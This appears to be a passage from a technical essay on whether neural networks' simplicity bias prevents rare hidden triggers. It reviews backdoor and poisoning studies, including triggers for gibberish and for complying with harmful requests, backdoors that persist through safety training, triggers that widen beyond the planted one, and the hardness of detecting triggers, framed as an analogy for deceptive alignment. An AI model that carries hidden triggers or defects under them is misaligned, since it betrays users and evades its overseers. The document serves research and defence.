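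Chen and colleagues show that architecture can change what "lowest degree" means. They study simplified models whose attention depends only on position. With absolute position embeddings, which represent each position separately, the model gives zero weight to interactions among positions that training never used. With relative embeddings, one parameter covers every pair of positions at the same distance, so a rule learned at early positions can carry over to later ones. Both models select a min-degree interpolator, but they build functions from different components, and degree is defined relative to those components. Predicting which exceptions a network will drop therefore requires knowing its components, which may not be parities of the raw input bits.

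Chen and colleagues also distinguish between having no training examples from the missing region and having a few. The tie-breaking argument applies only when there are none. A model trained only on three-digit addition may ignore every digit beyond the third, but adding a handful of five-digit examples can force it to use them.

The most recent test, in *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), repeats the x₁x₂ experiment with a four-layer transformer trained on 15-bit inputs, with the same corner withheld. Over five runs, the transformer scored 100% on the kinds of input it had seen and 0% on the missing corner. Its average test loss was 1.41, whereas the exact min-degree interpolator would have a mean squared error of 4 over all inputs. If the test weighted all inputs equally, the transformer's typical output on the missing corner was about −1.4, compared with −3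 for the interpolator. The output had the wrong sign, as the min-degree rule predicts, but there was much more leakage than Abbe and colleagues reported.

Ma and colleagues then added a trainable mask to the attention scores, with starting values that strongly favored interaction between the two relevant bits. Accuracy on the missing corner rose to 100% in all five runs. A mask with random starting values left it at 0%. Accuracy also stayed at 0% when they put the same attention pattern into the network's initial query and key weights instead, because training erased the pattern. With the mask, accuracy rose with the size of the favorable starting values, from 0% at ±5 to 59% on average at ±10 and 100% at ±20.

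All of these networks fitted the seen inputs perfectly, but on the missing corner they ranged from always wrong to always right. Designers can therefore override the preference for low degree, deliberately or by accident, without the training accuracy showing it. To get the wanted rule by overriding it, they must know in advance which parts of the input should interact. Ma and colleagues note that this knowledge is natural in logic and arithmetic but much less clear in language.

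## What networks learn when the training data reward a rare trigger

Language models can learn a trigger from documents that make up fewer than two in every million training tokens. The evidence comes from *backdoors*, conditional behaviors that someone plants by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behavior. Backdoors test simplicity bias directly, because a policy that ignores the trigger no longer fits the training data. If the bias always prevented networks from learning rare conditions, even when the data rewarded them, planting a backdoor would fail. The experiments also show that the condition a network learns from a small number of examples is sometimes broader than the planted one.

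### Trigger frequency in training and in deployment

In the 100-bit example, a training set of 100,000 random strings contains 0.1 triggered strings on average. Suppose we add 250 triggered strings and label the whole set with f. The trigger then holds on about 0.25% of the training examples, roughly 2,600 times its share of random strings. A policy that always cooperates gets those 250 examples wrong, while f gets every example right.

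The added examples don't help a tester who draws random strings, but they raise the average sensitivity of f over the training inputs. Each triggered string has sensitivity 20 and these strings make up 0.25% of the training inputs, so the average is about 20 × 0.25% = 0.05, more than a thousand times the value on random strings. By this measure, planting makes the trigger less simple but also more useful for fitting the training data, and the experiments show which effect is stronger.

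### Learning time where data are sparse

The spectral-bias experiments described earlier mostly used evenly spread training data. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) studied training when some regions contain more data than others. They used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training a very wide network as a linear problem. Any target then splits into patterns that the network learns independently. The error in each pattern is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ depends on the pattern, so the time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/λ.

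For inputs on a circle, with constant density D along each of several arcs, they show that a pattern v satisfies

v″ = −(cD/λ) v

for some constant c. Within an arc, the solutions are waves whose frequency κ satisfies κ² = cD/λ. Solving for λ gives a learning time proportional to κ²/D. Doubling the frequency makes learning four times slower, and halving the density makes it two times slower.

In an experiment with three arcs whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the measured learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. On the surface of a sphere, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, a shortfall that Basri and colleagues attribute to sampling. They proved the law for the circle and conjectured a similar one for higher dimensions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that frequency bias occurs in a wider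 range of uneven datasets.

Dense training data can therefore offset the bias toward low frequencies. In one example, a network fitted most of the high-frequency detail in a dense region before it fitted the low frequencies well in a sparse one. The rule that networks learn low frequencies first is reliable only across regions with similar amounts of data, and planting adds data exactly where f differs from g.

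The law also suggests how many triggered examples a network needs. If a share s of the training data is triggered and learning takes C/s steps, then with B examples per step the network trains on B × s × C/s = BC triggered examples before it learns the trigger, a number that doesn't depend on s. Diluting the triggered examples with ordinary data would therefore delay learning without changing how many are needed. This is a loose extrapolation from waves on a circle, but experiments on language models have found something very similar.

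### A nearly constant number of examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered through the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50.

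The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but the backdoor failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The second figure is 1.6 in a million, close to the trigger probability of 0.95 in a million in the running example. At the trigger probability, about 262 million random strings would include 250 triggered ones by chance. If the same threshold applied to the running example, a network could learn the 20-bit trigger from a large enough random training set without anyone adding triggered examples, as long as the labels rewarded it.

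The same pattern appeared for other behaviors. When Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Packing many poisoned examples into each batch raised the number required. The team suspects this is because a model needs a certain number of successive updates.

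So simplicity bias did not outweigh a higher loss on 1.6 tokens per million. The signal was probably stronger than that figure suggests, because an ordinary model assigns extremely low probability to random gibberish and so incurs a large loss on it. Producing gibberish is also a crude behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors, such as harmful actions by an agent in specific contexts, need more data.

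### When limited complexity keeps a trigger out

Some models do learn their task and miss the trigger. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained image classifiers to minimize

loss on clean images + β × loss on triggered images + λ × complexity penalty.

As β rises from 0 to 1, the loss on triggered test images falls, and a steeper fall means the classifier learns the trigger more readily. The simpler classifiers were trained on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair, usually with 10% of them altered.

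Strongly penalized classifiers learned the trigger slowly. Support vector machines with curved decision boundaries classified clean images accurately and responded little to the trigger when they had a strong penalty and a setting that kept the boundary smooth. Linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the trigger, while the more flexible support vector machines could learn it without doing so.

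This is good evidence that limiting complexity can exclude a rewarded trigger. The results for neural networks are less encouraging. The team fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on ten classes:

| Network | Passes through the data | Trigger success, 5% poisoned | Trigger success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 42% | 88% | 96% |
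| ResNet18 | 50 | 53% | 89% | 97% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 81% | 95% | 99% |

The larger network and the longer training raised both clean accuracy and trigger success. A developer who tunes for accuracy would therefore move away from the smaller network and shorter training, which offer some protection.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a clearer separation in a language model. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to fine-tune a model while its original weights stay fixed. The adapter's *rank* limits how much it can change the model. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model's instructions. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean prompts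 was between 95% and 97% at every rank.

The lower rank had enough capacity for the task but not quite enough for the task plus the exception. But a useful exception would compete for the same capacity. The larger model was also less protected in Lelle's preprint. Five poisoned examples had no effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but produced a 58% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

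### Sensitivity near a learned trigger

If a learned trigger behaved like the 20-bit condition on a constant base policy, triggered inputs would be unusually sensitive. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in image classifiers, whose predictions changed less under random noise on images with a working trigger than on clean images. They added noise to each image 250 times and measured the entropy of the predicted classes, which is zero when the prediction never changes.

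The stability increased with the strength of the backdoor. Across 17 backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between average entropy and trigger success was −0.77. Across 79 combinations of network and target class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was −0.58.

The toy model gives the same result when the base policy depends on the input. Suppose the base policy is the parity of the 80 bits outside the trigger, and the triggered policy always defects when the 20 trigger bits match. Under the base policy alone, every string has sensitivity 80. Under the triggered policy, those 80 bits stop mattering on triggered strings, and flipping a trigger bit changes the output only if the base policy would cooperate. Sensitivity is therefore 20 on half of the triggered strings and 0 on the other half. The trigger overrides everything else in the input, so it removes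 more sensitivity than it adds.

The noise also changes the trigger patch slightly. A network that still responds to the altered patch has learned a condition broader than the exact patch.

Stable predictions do not prove that someone planted a trigger, though. Grosse and colleagues used a standard method to search trained networks for patterns that make a network assign many images to the same class. They found such patterns even in networks trained only on clean data, and predictions on images with these patterns were also stable.

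### Persistence through later training

A developer who trains on poisoned data will usually train the model further before release. According to Lelle's summary of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, planted behavior could survive standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Souly and colleagues, the behavior was more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger's team had not planted it during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues did plant backdoors during pretraining, and their gibberish trigger survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

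The 100-bit example suggests why a trigger might persist. Suppose a developer trains f further on 100,000 random strings with correct labels. Probably none of these strings contains the trigger, so no example directly penalizes the network's response to it. Further training can still remove that response if updates from other examples happen to change the weights that produce it.

Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger slowly became less effective. It had worked almost perfectly in three versions of the model, but declined at a different rate in each. A pull toward simpler functions would explain the decline, but so would ordinary forgetting, and the experiment does not separate the two.

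### Triggers wider than the planted one

Even when the data reward a trigger, they rarely determine exactly which strings should trigger defection. In the training set of 100,000 random strings and 250 added triggered ones, a policy that checks only 17 of the 20 trigger bits still defects on every triggered string. The expected number of random strings on which it wrongly defects is 100,000 × (2⁻¹⁷ − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.67, so it has about a 51% chance of making no mistakes.

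A wider trigger that checks only 17 of f's 20 trigger bits causes defection eight times as often as f. There are 1,140 such triggers, and on average about 585 of them fit the training data perfectly. Near misses labeled "cooperate" would rule many of them out, but only about two of the 100,000 random strings match exactly 19 of the 20 bits.

The measures from earlier sections rank the two policies differently. The planted policy f is very slightly simpler by average sensitivity, at about 0.00004 compared with 0.00026 for the wider policy with the 17-bit trigger. But the wider policy is simpler by degree, because it has no terms above degree 17, while f has terms of degree 20. A learner that prefers low degree would remove a trigger that no example supports, but would widen one that the examples reward.

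Lelle observed both wide and narrow learned triggers. One planted trigger cited a particular section of one RFC, a numbered document in the series that defines internet standards. A model trained on this citation responded to references to any RFC, with 96% average success, but only 17% of the time to citations of standards from other bodies, such as ISO, that had the same structure. It had learned roughly the condition "mentions an RFC", which is broader than the planted phrase and narrower than "cites a technical standard".

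A model from another family, trained on the same phrase, learned a different condition. It responded to almost any opening that began with the lowercase word "per", the first word of the planted phrase. These openings had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other openings. The planted examples fit both conditions, so the difference must come from the models or their earlier training. With a longer trigger made of common English words, the learned condition depended on several words together. It still held after changes to the verb and the ending but did not extend to any other category of phrase that Lelle tried.

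Souly and colleagues also found fairly precise triggers. Their language-switching and harmful-request models usually behaved normally when tested on phrases that resembled the trigger. These tests cover only the kinds of resemblance the experimenters think of. For example, someone who tested Lelle's RFC model only on ISO citations would have concluded that its trigger was narrow.

Researchers can use the network itself to search for less obvious alternatives to the trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in image classifiers and measured the average shift each trigger caused in the network's internal features. They then searched for other small changes to an image that moved the features in the same direction and made the network predict the class tied to the trigger. The search succeeded on 63% to 100% of images, depending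 on the network, dataset and trigger.

Two repair methods cut the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 21%, but new searches for alternative triggers on the repaired networks still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that removing a known trigger can leave the underlying backdoor in place.

That conclusion is plausible, but the search results are weak evidence for it. The search optimizes the changes separately for each image, so they do not form a single wider condition. They might also be ordinary *adversarial examples*, small computed changes that make even clean networks misclassify an input. For ResNet-18, a standard search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded at least as often in every comparison with the same limit on pixel changes. The main text reports no such search on clean networks, and the patterns that Grosse and colleagues found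 in clean networks show why one is needed.

In a more informative experiment, Abad and colleagues moved the internal features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction. Moving them 60% as far as the real trigger does raised the average probability of the planted class from about 7% to about 90%. An input that shifts the features only part of the way could therefore set off the behavior.

Attackers can also widen triggers on purpose. *Lilith* (2026) studies how behavior learned from one trigger can extend to triggers absent from training, using a method that shapes the network's internal representations to cause this. Deliberate widening does not show what a network would do without such a method, but Lelle's RFC trigger widened without one.

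### What planted triggers show about unplanted ones

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the experimenters trained for the behavior they found. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on held-out data, but nobody concludes from this that ordinary training tends to produce such networks. By the same reasoning, a planted trigger is weak evidence about whether a trigger would arise when nothing rewards it.

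Defenders of the experiments reply that the effort needed to train a behavior into a model is evidence of how natural that behavior is for it. Many behaviors are beyond a given model, however hard developers train it. If a few hundred documents among billions of tokens are enough to produce conditional misbehavior, then such behavior can't be very unnatural for a language model, contrary to what some people have claimed.

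The reply counters the claim that networks cannot learn rare exceptions, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a network would adopt an unrewarded one. An idealized learner might initially favor g over f and update its odds on the data, assuming that 1% of labels are wrong. Each triggered example labeled "defect" is then 99 times as likely under f as under g, so 250 such examples shift the odds toward f by a factor of 99²⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁹⁹.

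This learner would favor f even if it had started with odds of 10⁴⁹⁸ to 1 against it. Without triggered examples, it would essentially never choose f. A learner with no initial preference would also learn the trigger from 250 examples, so we can infer little from that success about how strong the bias is when the data contain no triggered examples. The failure with 100 documents doesn't show a strong bias either, because gradient descent moves in small steps and 100 documents may provide too few of them.

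Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that models often develop "natural Trojans", exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted and that come from shortcuts in ordinary training data. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The finding comes from TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research program on detecting and removing backdoors. According to the report, removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

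Natural Trojans are a partial answer to the objection because they arise without an attacker, but they are still closer to planted triggers than to an unrewarded hidden goal. Using the grass as a cue improves accuracy on the training pictures, so the ordinary data provide the reward that an attacker would otherwise have to add.

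## Worst-case sensitivity as the alternative measure

A rare trigger barely changes average measures, because they multiply its effect by its probability. *Worst-case sensitivity*, the largest sensitivity at any single input, is not weighted by probability. The 20-bit trigger scores 20, always cooperating scores 0, and more selective triggers score higher. A strong preference for low worst-case sensitivity would therefore disfavor hidden triggers, but it would disfavor majority, which scores 51, even more. The evidence that training has such a preference is also weak, and measuring worst-case sensitivity can be as hard as finding the trigger.

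### Four related measures

Three other measures are closely related to worst-case sensitivity:

- *Block sensitivity* allows several bits to flip together. At a given input, it is the largest number of non-overlapping blocks of bits that would each change the output if flipped.
- *Certificate complexity* at an input is the smallest number of bits whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other bits are.
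- The *degree* of a policy is the highest degree of any parity with a non-zero coefficient.

For the first two, a policy's score is the largest value at any input.

In the 100-bit example, sensitivity reaches its maximum of 20 on the triggered strings. Block sensitivity is also 20, because every block that turns the trigger off must contain a trigger bit. Certificate complexity is 20 too, because it takes all 20 trigger bits to guarantee defection, while a single wrong one guarantees cooperation. The degree is 20, as the Fourier expansion showed.

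| Policy on 100 bits | Worst-case sensitivity | Block sensitivity | Certificate complexity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect if any of ten separate 10-bit groups is all 0s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Defect on the 20-bit trigger | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defect on a 40-bit trigger | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority | 51 | 51 | 51 | 100 |
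| Defect on a single string | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A single-string trigger scores the same as parity, although its average sensitivity is only about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. Majority has equal scores in the first three columns because it is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns cooperation into defection. Noam Nisan showed that sensitivity equals certificate complexity for monotone functions, and *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* (2024) restates this result.

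Sensitivity is never larger than block sensitivity, since a single bit counts as a block. Block sensitivity is never larger than certificate complexity, since a certificate must include a bit from every block that can change the output. There are also bounds in the other direction. Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, list the best known relations among these and other measures. Writing s for worst-case sensitivity, the relevant ones are:

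- certificate complexity ≤ block sensitivity × s
- block sensitivity ≤ degree²
- degree ≤ s²

Together they give block sensitivity ≤ s⁴ and certificate complexity ≤ s⁵, so a policy that scores low on one measure can't score extremely high on another.

### Huang's theorem

The last relation went unproved for nearly thirty years. *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2015) proved an upper bound on certificate complexity that was still exponential in s. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) then showed that worst-case sensitivity is at least the square root of degree.

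The proof starts with a policy of degree d. We choose a degree-d parity with a non-zero coefficient and fix all the bits outside it to 0, which leaves a policy on d bits that still has degree d. Because this policy has a non-zero coefficient on the parity of all d bits, it agrees with that parity on either more or fewer than half of the strings. Let H be the larger of the set where they agree and the set where they disagree. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so if two neighbors (strings that differ in exactly one bit) are both in H, the policy's output also differs between them. The policy's sensitivity at each string in H is therefore at least the number of neighbors that string has in H.

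We still need to show that some string in H has at least √d neighbors there. Huang assigns a plus or minus sign to each edge of the cube so that the resulting matrix A satisfies A² = dI, which makes half of its eigenvalues √d and half −√d. Deleting the rows and columns of all strings outside H leaves more than half of them, so by Cauchy's interlacing theorem the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √d. Its largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbors that any string has in H, which proves the claim.

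The table's ten-group policy has a degree of 100 and a sensitivity of 10, which shows that the bound is tight. The relation between sensitivity and block sensitivity is less settled. The largest known gap is quadratic, while the proved limit is quartic, and *On Separation between the Degree of a Boolean Function* (2021) lowers that limit by only a constant factor, about 14%.

### The measure applied to triggers

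If the base policy is constant, the edge-isoperimetric inequality from earlier implies that some triggered string has a sensitivity of at least log₂(1/p). A trigger that fires on one in a million strings therefore has a worst-case sensitivity of at least 20, whichever strings those are.

A similar bound holds for any base policy g. Along an edge that leads out of the trigger set, f and g disagree at one end and agree at the other, so exactly one of them changes its output. Some triggered string has at least log₂(1/p) such edges, which gives

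worst-case sensitivity of f + worst-case sensitivity of g ≥ log₂(1/p).

If training could only produce policies that score 9 or less, it could never produce two policies that differ on only one string in a million. But that limit would also exclude majority. Raising it to 51 would allow majority, but also both the 20-bit and the 40-bit trigger.

Majority has higher worst-case sensitivity than f, yet we would hardly call it treacherous, which is a problem for anyone who wants to argue from this measure. Majority changes its output only when the vote is nearly tied, but its score is higher because many different bits can break a near-tie. Like frequency, worst-case sensitivity also can't distinguish a rare safety refusal from a rare defection.

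Adding a trigger to a complicated base policy can leave this measure almost unchanged. Suppose the base policy is majority and the triggered policy defects whenever the 20 bits match. An untriggered string has at most one triggered neighbor, so its sensitivity rises by at most 1. A triggered string has a sensitivity of at most 20. The worst-case score therefore goes from 51 to at most 52. Because the measure is a maximum, a trigger has little effect on it unless triggered strings are more sensitive than the most sensitive string under the base policy.

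Even so, a preference for low worst-case sensitivity would affect training differently from a preference for low average sensitivity. It would work against the shift from a 20-bit to a 40-bit trigger that Hubinger's account of retraining suggests, because that shift doubles worst-case sensitivity on a constant base. It would also favor the wider 17-bit trigger when the data reward a trigger without fully specifying it.

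### Lipschitz constants

For functions of real numbers, the usual worst-case measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest K for which

|F(u) − F(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, K is the largest length of the gradient at any input.

A narrow dip in a score can make the maximum gradient length large while the average stays small. Suppose a score is +1 everywhere except in a small ball of radius r, where it falls linearly to −1 at the center. The gradient has length 2/r inside the ball and 0 outside. As r shrinks, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit, but in two or more dimensions the average gradient length goes to 0.

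The sum of parities that equals f on bit strings also defines a smooth function for bit values between 0 and 1, and worst-case sensitivity determines its Lipschitz constant exactly. At a corner of the cube, the function's slope along one bit is ±2 if flipping that bit changes the output and 0 otherwise, so the gradient has length 2√(sensitivity). The largest gradient in the cube occurs at a corner, so the Lipschitz constant is 2√20, or about 8.9, for f, compared with 14.3 for majority and 20 for parity.

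However, a network can fill in the values between bit strings differently. For example, the score at x can be the minimum of f(v) + 2‖x − v‖ over all bit strings v. This score equals f on every string and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The same construction works for any non-constant policy, including parity. With scores of ±1, the constant can't be lower than 2, because some neighboring strings, which are a distance of 1 apart, have scores that differ by 2. A preference for low Lipschitz constants therefore need not favor copying one bit over computing f.

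### Whether training favors low worst-case sensitivity

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. Their lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient on the training inputs, and their upper bound is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256 units on a small digit dataset, training increased the lower bound 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the increases were 40-fold and 10-fold.

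These increases don't refute a preference for low Lipschitz constants, because a network has to become steeper to separate classes at all. The useful comparison is between networks that do the task equally well. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two small image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier trained with a standard optimizer and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other, trained with a different optimizer and a limit on each layer's weights, had a bound of 15.2. Standard training therefore produced a network whose bound was about 500 times that of an equally accurate alternative.

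Both figures are upper bounds, so the true constants could be much closer together. But the networks also behaved differently under attack. Newhouse and colleagues computed adversarial changes to 2,000 test images, and the constrained network stayed more accurate as they allowed larger changes. The standard network started out more confident in the correct class, but its confidence dropped sharply.

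Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence against a strong bias toward low worst-case sensitivity. If training reliably produced functions with low worst-case sensitivity, tiny changes to ordinary images would not change the predicted class. Luo and colleagues still list adversarial vulnerability as a major concern in 2026. These examples lie near ordinary inputs, whereas a hidden trigger could be far from all of them. Still, if the bias is too weak to remove sharp changes near the training data, there is little reason to expect it to remove them elsewhere.

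Larger networks provide some evidence in the other direction. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that the bounds peak when a network is barely large enough to fit its training data and are lower for still larger networks. Khromov and Singh found the same pattern. The pattern could reflect a real bias toward low Lipschitz constants, although a lower bound measured at the training inputs would miss a trigger that never appears in the training data.

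Language models are harder to assess because standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues modified the architecture to obtain one and trained a transformer with 145 million parameters on internet text. With a bound below 10, it predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The bound greatly overstates what happens on real text. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

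The theorem of Kövér and colleagues based on a single sensitive string doesn't help here, because it excludes useful policies along with f. The backdoor experiments show that networks readily learn sharp exceptions when these improve the fit to the training data.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

A tester who draws random strings needs an average of 1/p, or about 1.05 million, to find one that contains the 20-bit trigger. If the tester also flips each bit of every sampled string in turn, the average rises to about 5 million evaluations. About one string in 50,000 is triggered or has a triggered neighbor, but testing a string and its 100 neighbors takes 101 evaluations. Once the tester has a triggered string, 100 more evaluations are enough to measure its sensitivity and identify all 20 trigger bits.

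Access to the network's internals can make the search much easier. If the network computes f from a score of 19.5 minus the number of matching trigger bits, the tester can flip each bit of any string, watch the score, and identify the trigger after 101 evaluations. This method doesn't work for every trigger. If a model defects when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, changing any bit of either factor would switch the defection off. Its worst-case sensitivity is therefore around 2,000, but nobody can write down an input that would show this.

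Measurements of Lipschitz constants have the same problem. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so Khromov and Singh rely on bounds, and for ResNet50 on ImageNet their upper and lower bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. They argue that the lower bound is usually the better guide. In a two-dimensional example, the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and a dense search of a million points raised the estimate only to 144.2. The lower bound is close in this example because the training points lie near the places where the output changes, so it would fail for a trigger missing from the data.

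Complexity theory also limits what any general method can do. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network computes a constant function is co-NP-complete. One input with a different output would show that the function is not constant, but finding such an input can be as hard as finding a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. If the base policy is constant, deciding whether the network has any trigger is the same problem.

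Wurm also studies triggers that work as patches. Given a network, some input positions, a finite set of values for them and a target class, the problem is to decide whether some way of filling those positions forces the target class, whatever the rest of the input contains. The 20-bit trigger is such a patch because its 20 values force defection regardless of the other 80 bits. Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible response.

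The proof uses a network that counts how many clauses of a logical formula its input satisfies. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, the rest of the input sets the others, and the network outputs the target class unless every clause is satisfied. A working trigger is then a setting of the patch's variables that makes the formula unsatisfiable.

Certifying robustness, which means checking only that all allowed inputs get the right class, is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than finding triggers. A method that finds triggers through polynomially many robustness checks therefore cannot be complete unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

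The restriction to a finite set of values matters because, in Wurm's construction, a patch value of ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false. A search over all real numbers can therefore find a trigger in a network where none of the permitted values works. Whether the real-valued version is equally hard remains open. All these results concern the most difficult networks, so the networks that training produces may usually be easy to check.

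### Detecting a trigger when it appears

A monitor that already has the suspicious input avoids the search. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a base policy g from some class of policies.
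2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a policy f from the same class that differs from g at x* and on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either g with a random input or f with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which. The defender has a full description of the policy.

In the running example, g always cooperates, and f defects whenever an input matches x* on 20 chosen bits, so ε = 2⁻²⁰. The defender could win almost every time by flipping the input's bits one at a time and checking whether f's output changes, because f has sensitivity 20 at x* and almost always has sensitivity 0 at a random string.

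The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew x* from the start, g could be the policy that defects only on x*, and f could move the exception to another random string. In both cases, the defender would see a policy with one exception and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that for classes of large VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

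max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor that stays within fixed limits. The defender samples somewhat fewer than 1/ε inputs, so that f and g probably agree on all of them, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output at the suspicious input. After repeating this many times, the defender raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the actual output.

Suppose the class contains the policy that always cooperates and every policy that defects exactly when certain bits have required values. Each of the 100 bits can be required to be 0, required to be 1 or ignored, so there are about 3¹⁰⁰ such policies and the VC dimension is at most 158. The proof then bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 0.2% for ε = 2⁻²⁰. If the class instead contains every policy on 100 bits, its VC dimension is 2¹⁰⁰ and the defender can do no better than guess, because a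 rare exception is suspicious only when the class is too limited to include most exceptions.

Computing time also matters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender has an efficient method whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximately learn any policy in it from examples. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method exists. The attacker starts with a policy that looks random, reverses its output on x*, and disguises the resulting circuit so that the exception is undetectable. Checking sensitivity wouldn't help, because reversing the output at one string changes the sensitivity there from s to 100 − s, and both numbers are typically near 50 for a policy that looks random.

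Decision trees, which test one bit at a time until they reach an answer, are much easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to count the tests the tree performs on the suspicious input. If g reaches its answer on x* after a tests and f after b tests, the two policies disagree on at least a 2^−(a+b) share of all strings. A rare trigger therefore needs a long path in at least one of the trees. A tree of moderate size rarely sends a random input down a long path, so g's path is probably short and f's is long. A simple tree for f performs 20 tests on a triggered string and about two on a typical one.

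Christiano and colleagues call a method like this *mechanistic* because it looks at how the policy computes its answer. A similar method for general logical formulas would look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read in which this fails. Two formulas differ on exactly one string, yet every gate in the altered formula receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time.

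They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment and note its limits. The condition under which a deceptive model defects comes from the architecture and the training data, not from a random draw. A defense that learns a replacement policy is also less reassuring, since similar learning produced the deceptive model. But developers can have the entire training record, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender with the secret key used to build f could easily detect the trigger.

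## Description length of a rare trigger

The trigger in the 100-bit example takes about 89 bits to describe, even though it changes the output on only one string in a million. If the prior probability of a policy halves with each extra bit, any particular 20-bit trigger is extremely unlikely, but there are about 2⁸⁹ of them, so the probability of having some trigger depends only on the few bits needed to declare one. Researchers also disagree about whether a hidden conditional goal adds any bits, because a deceptive model could have a shorter program than a well-behaved one.

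### The cost of adding a trigger

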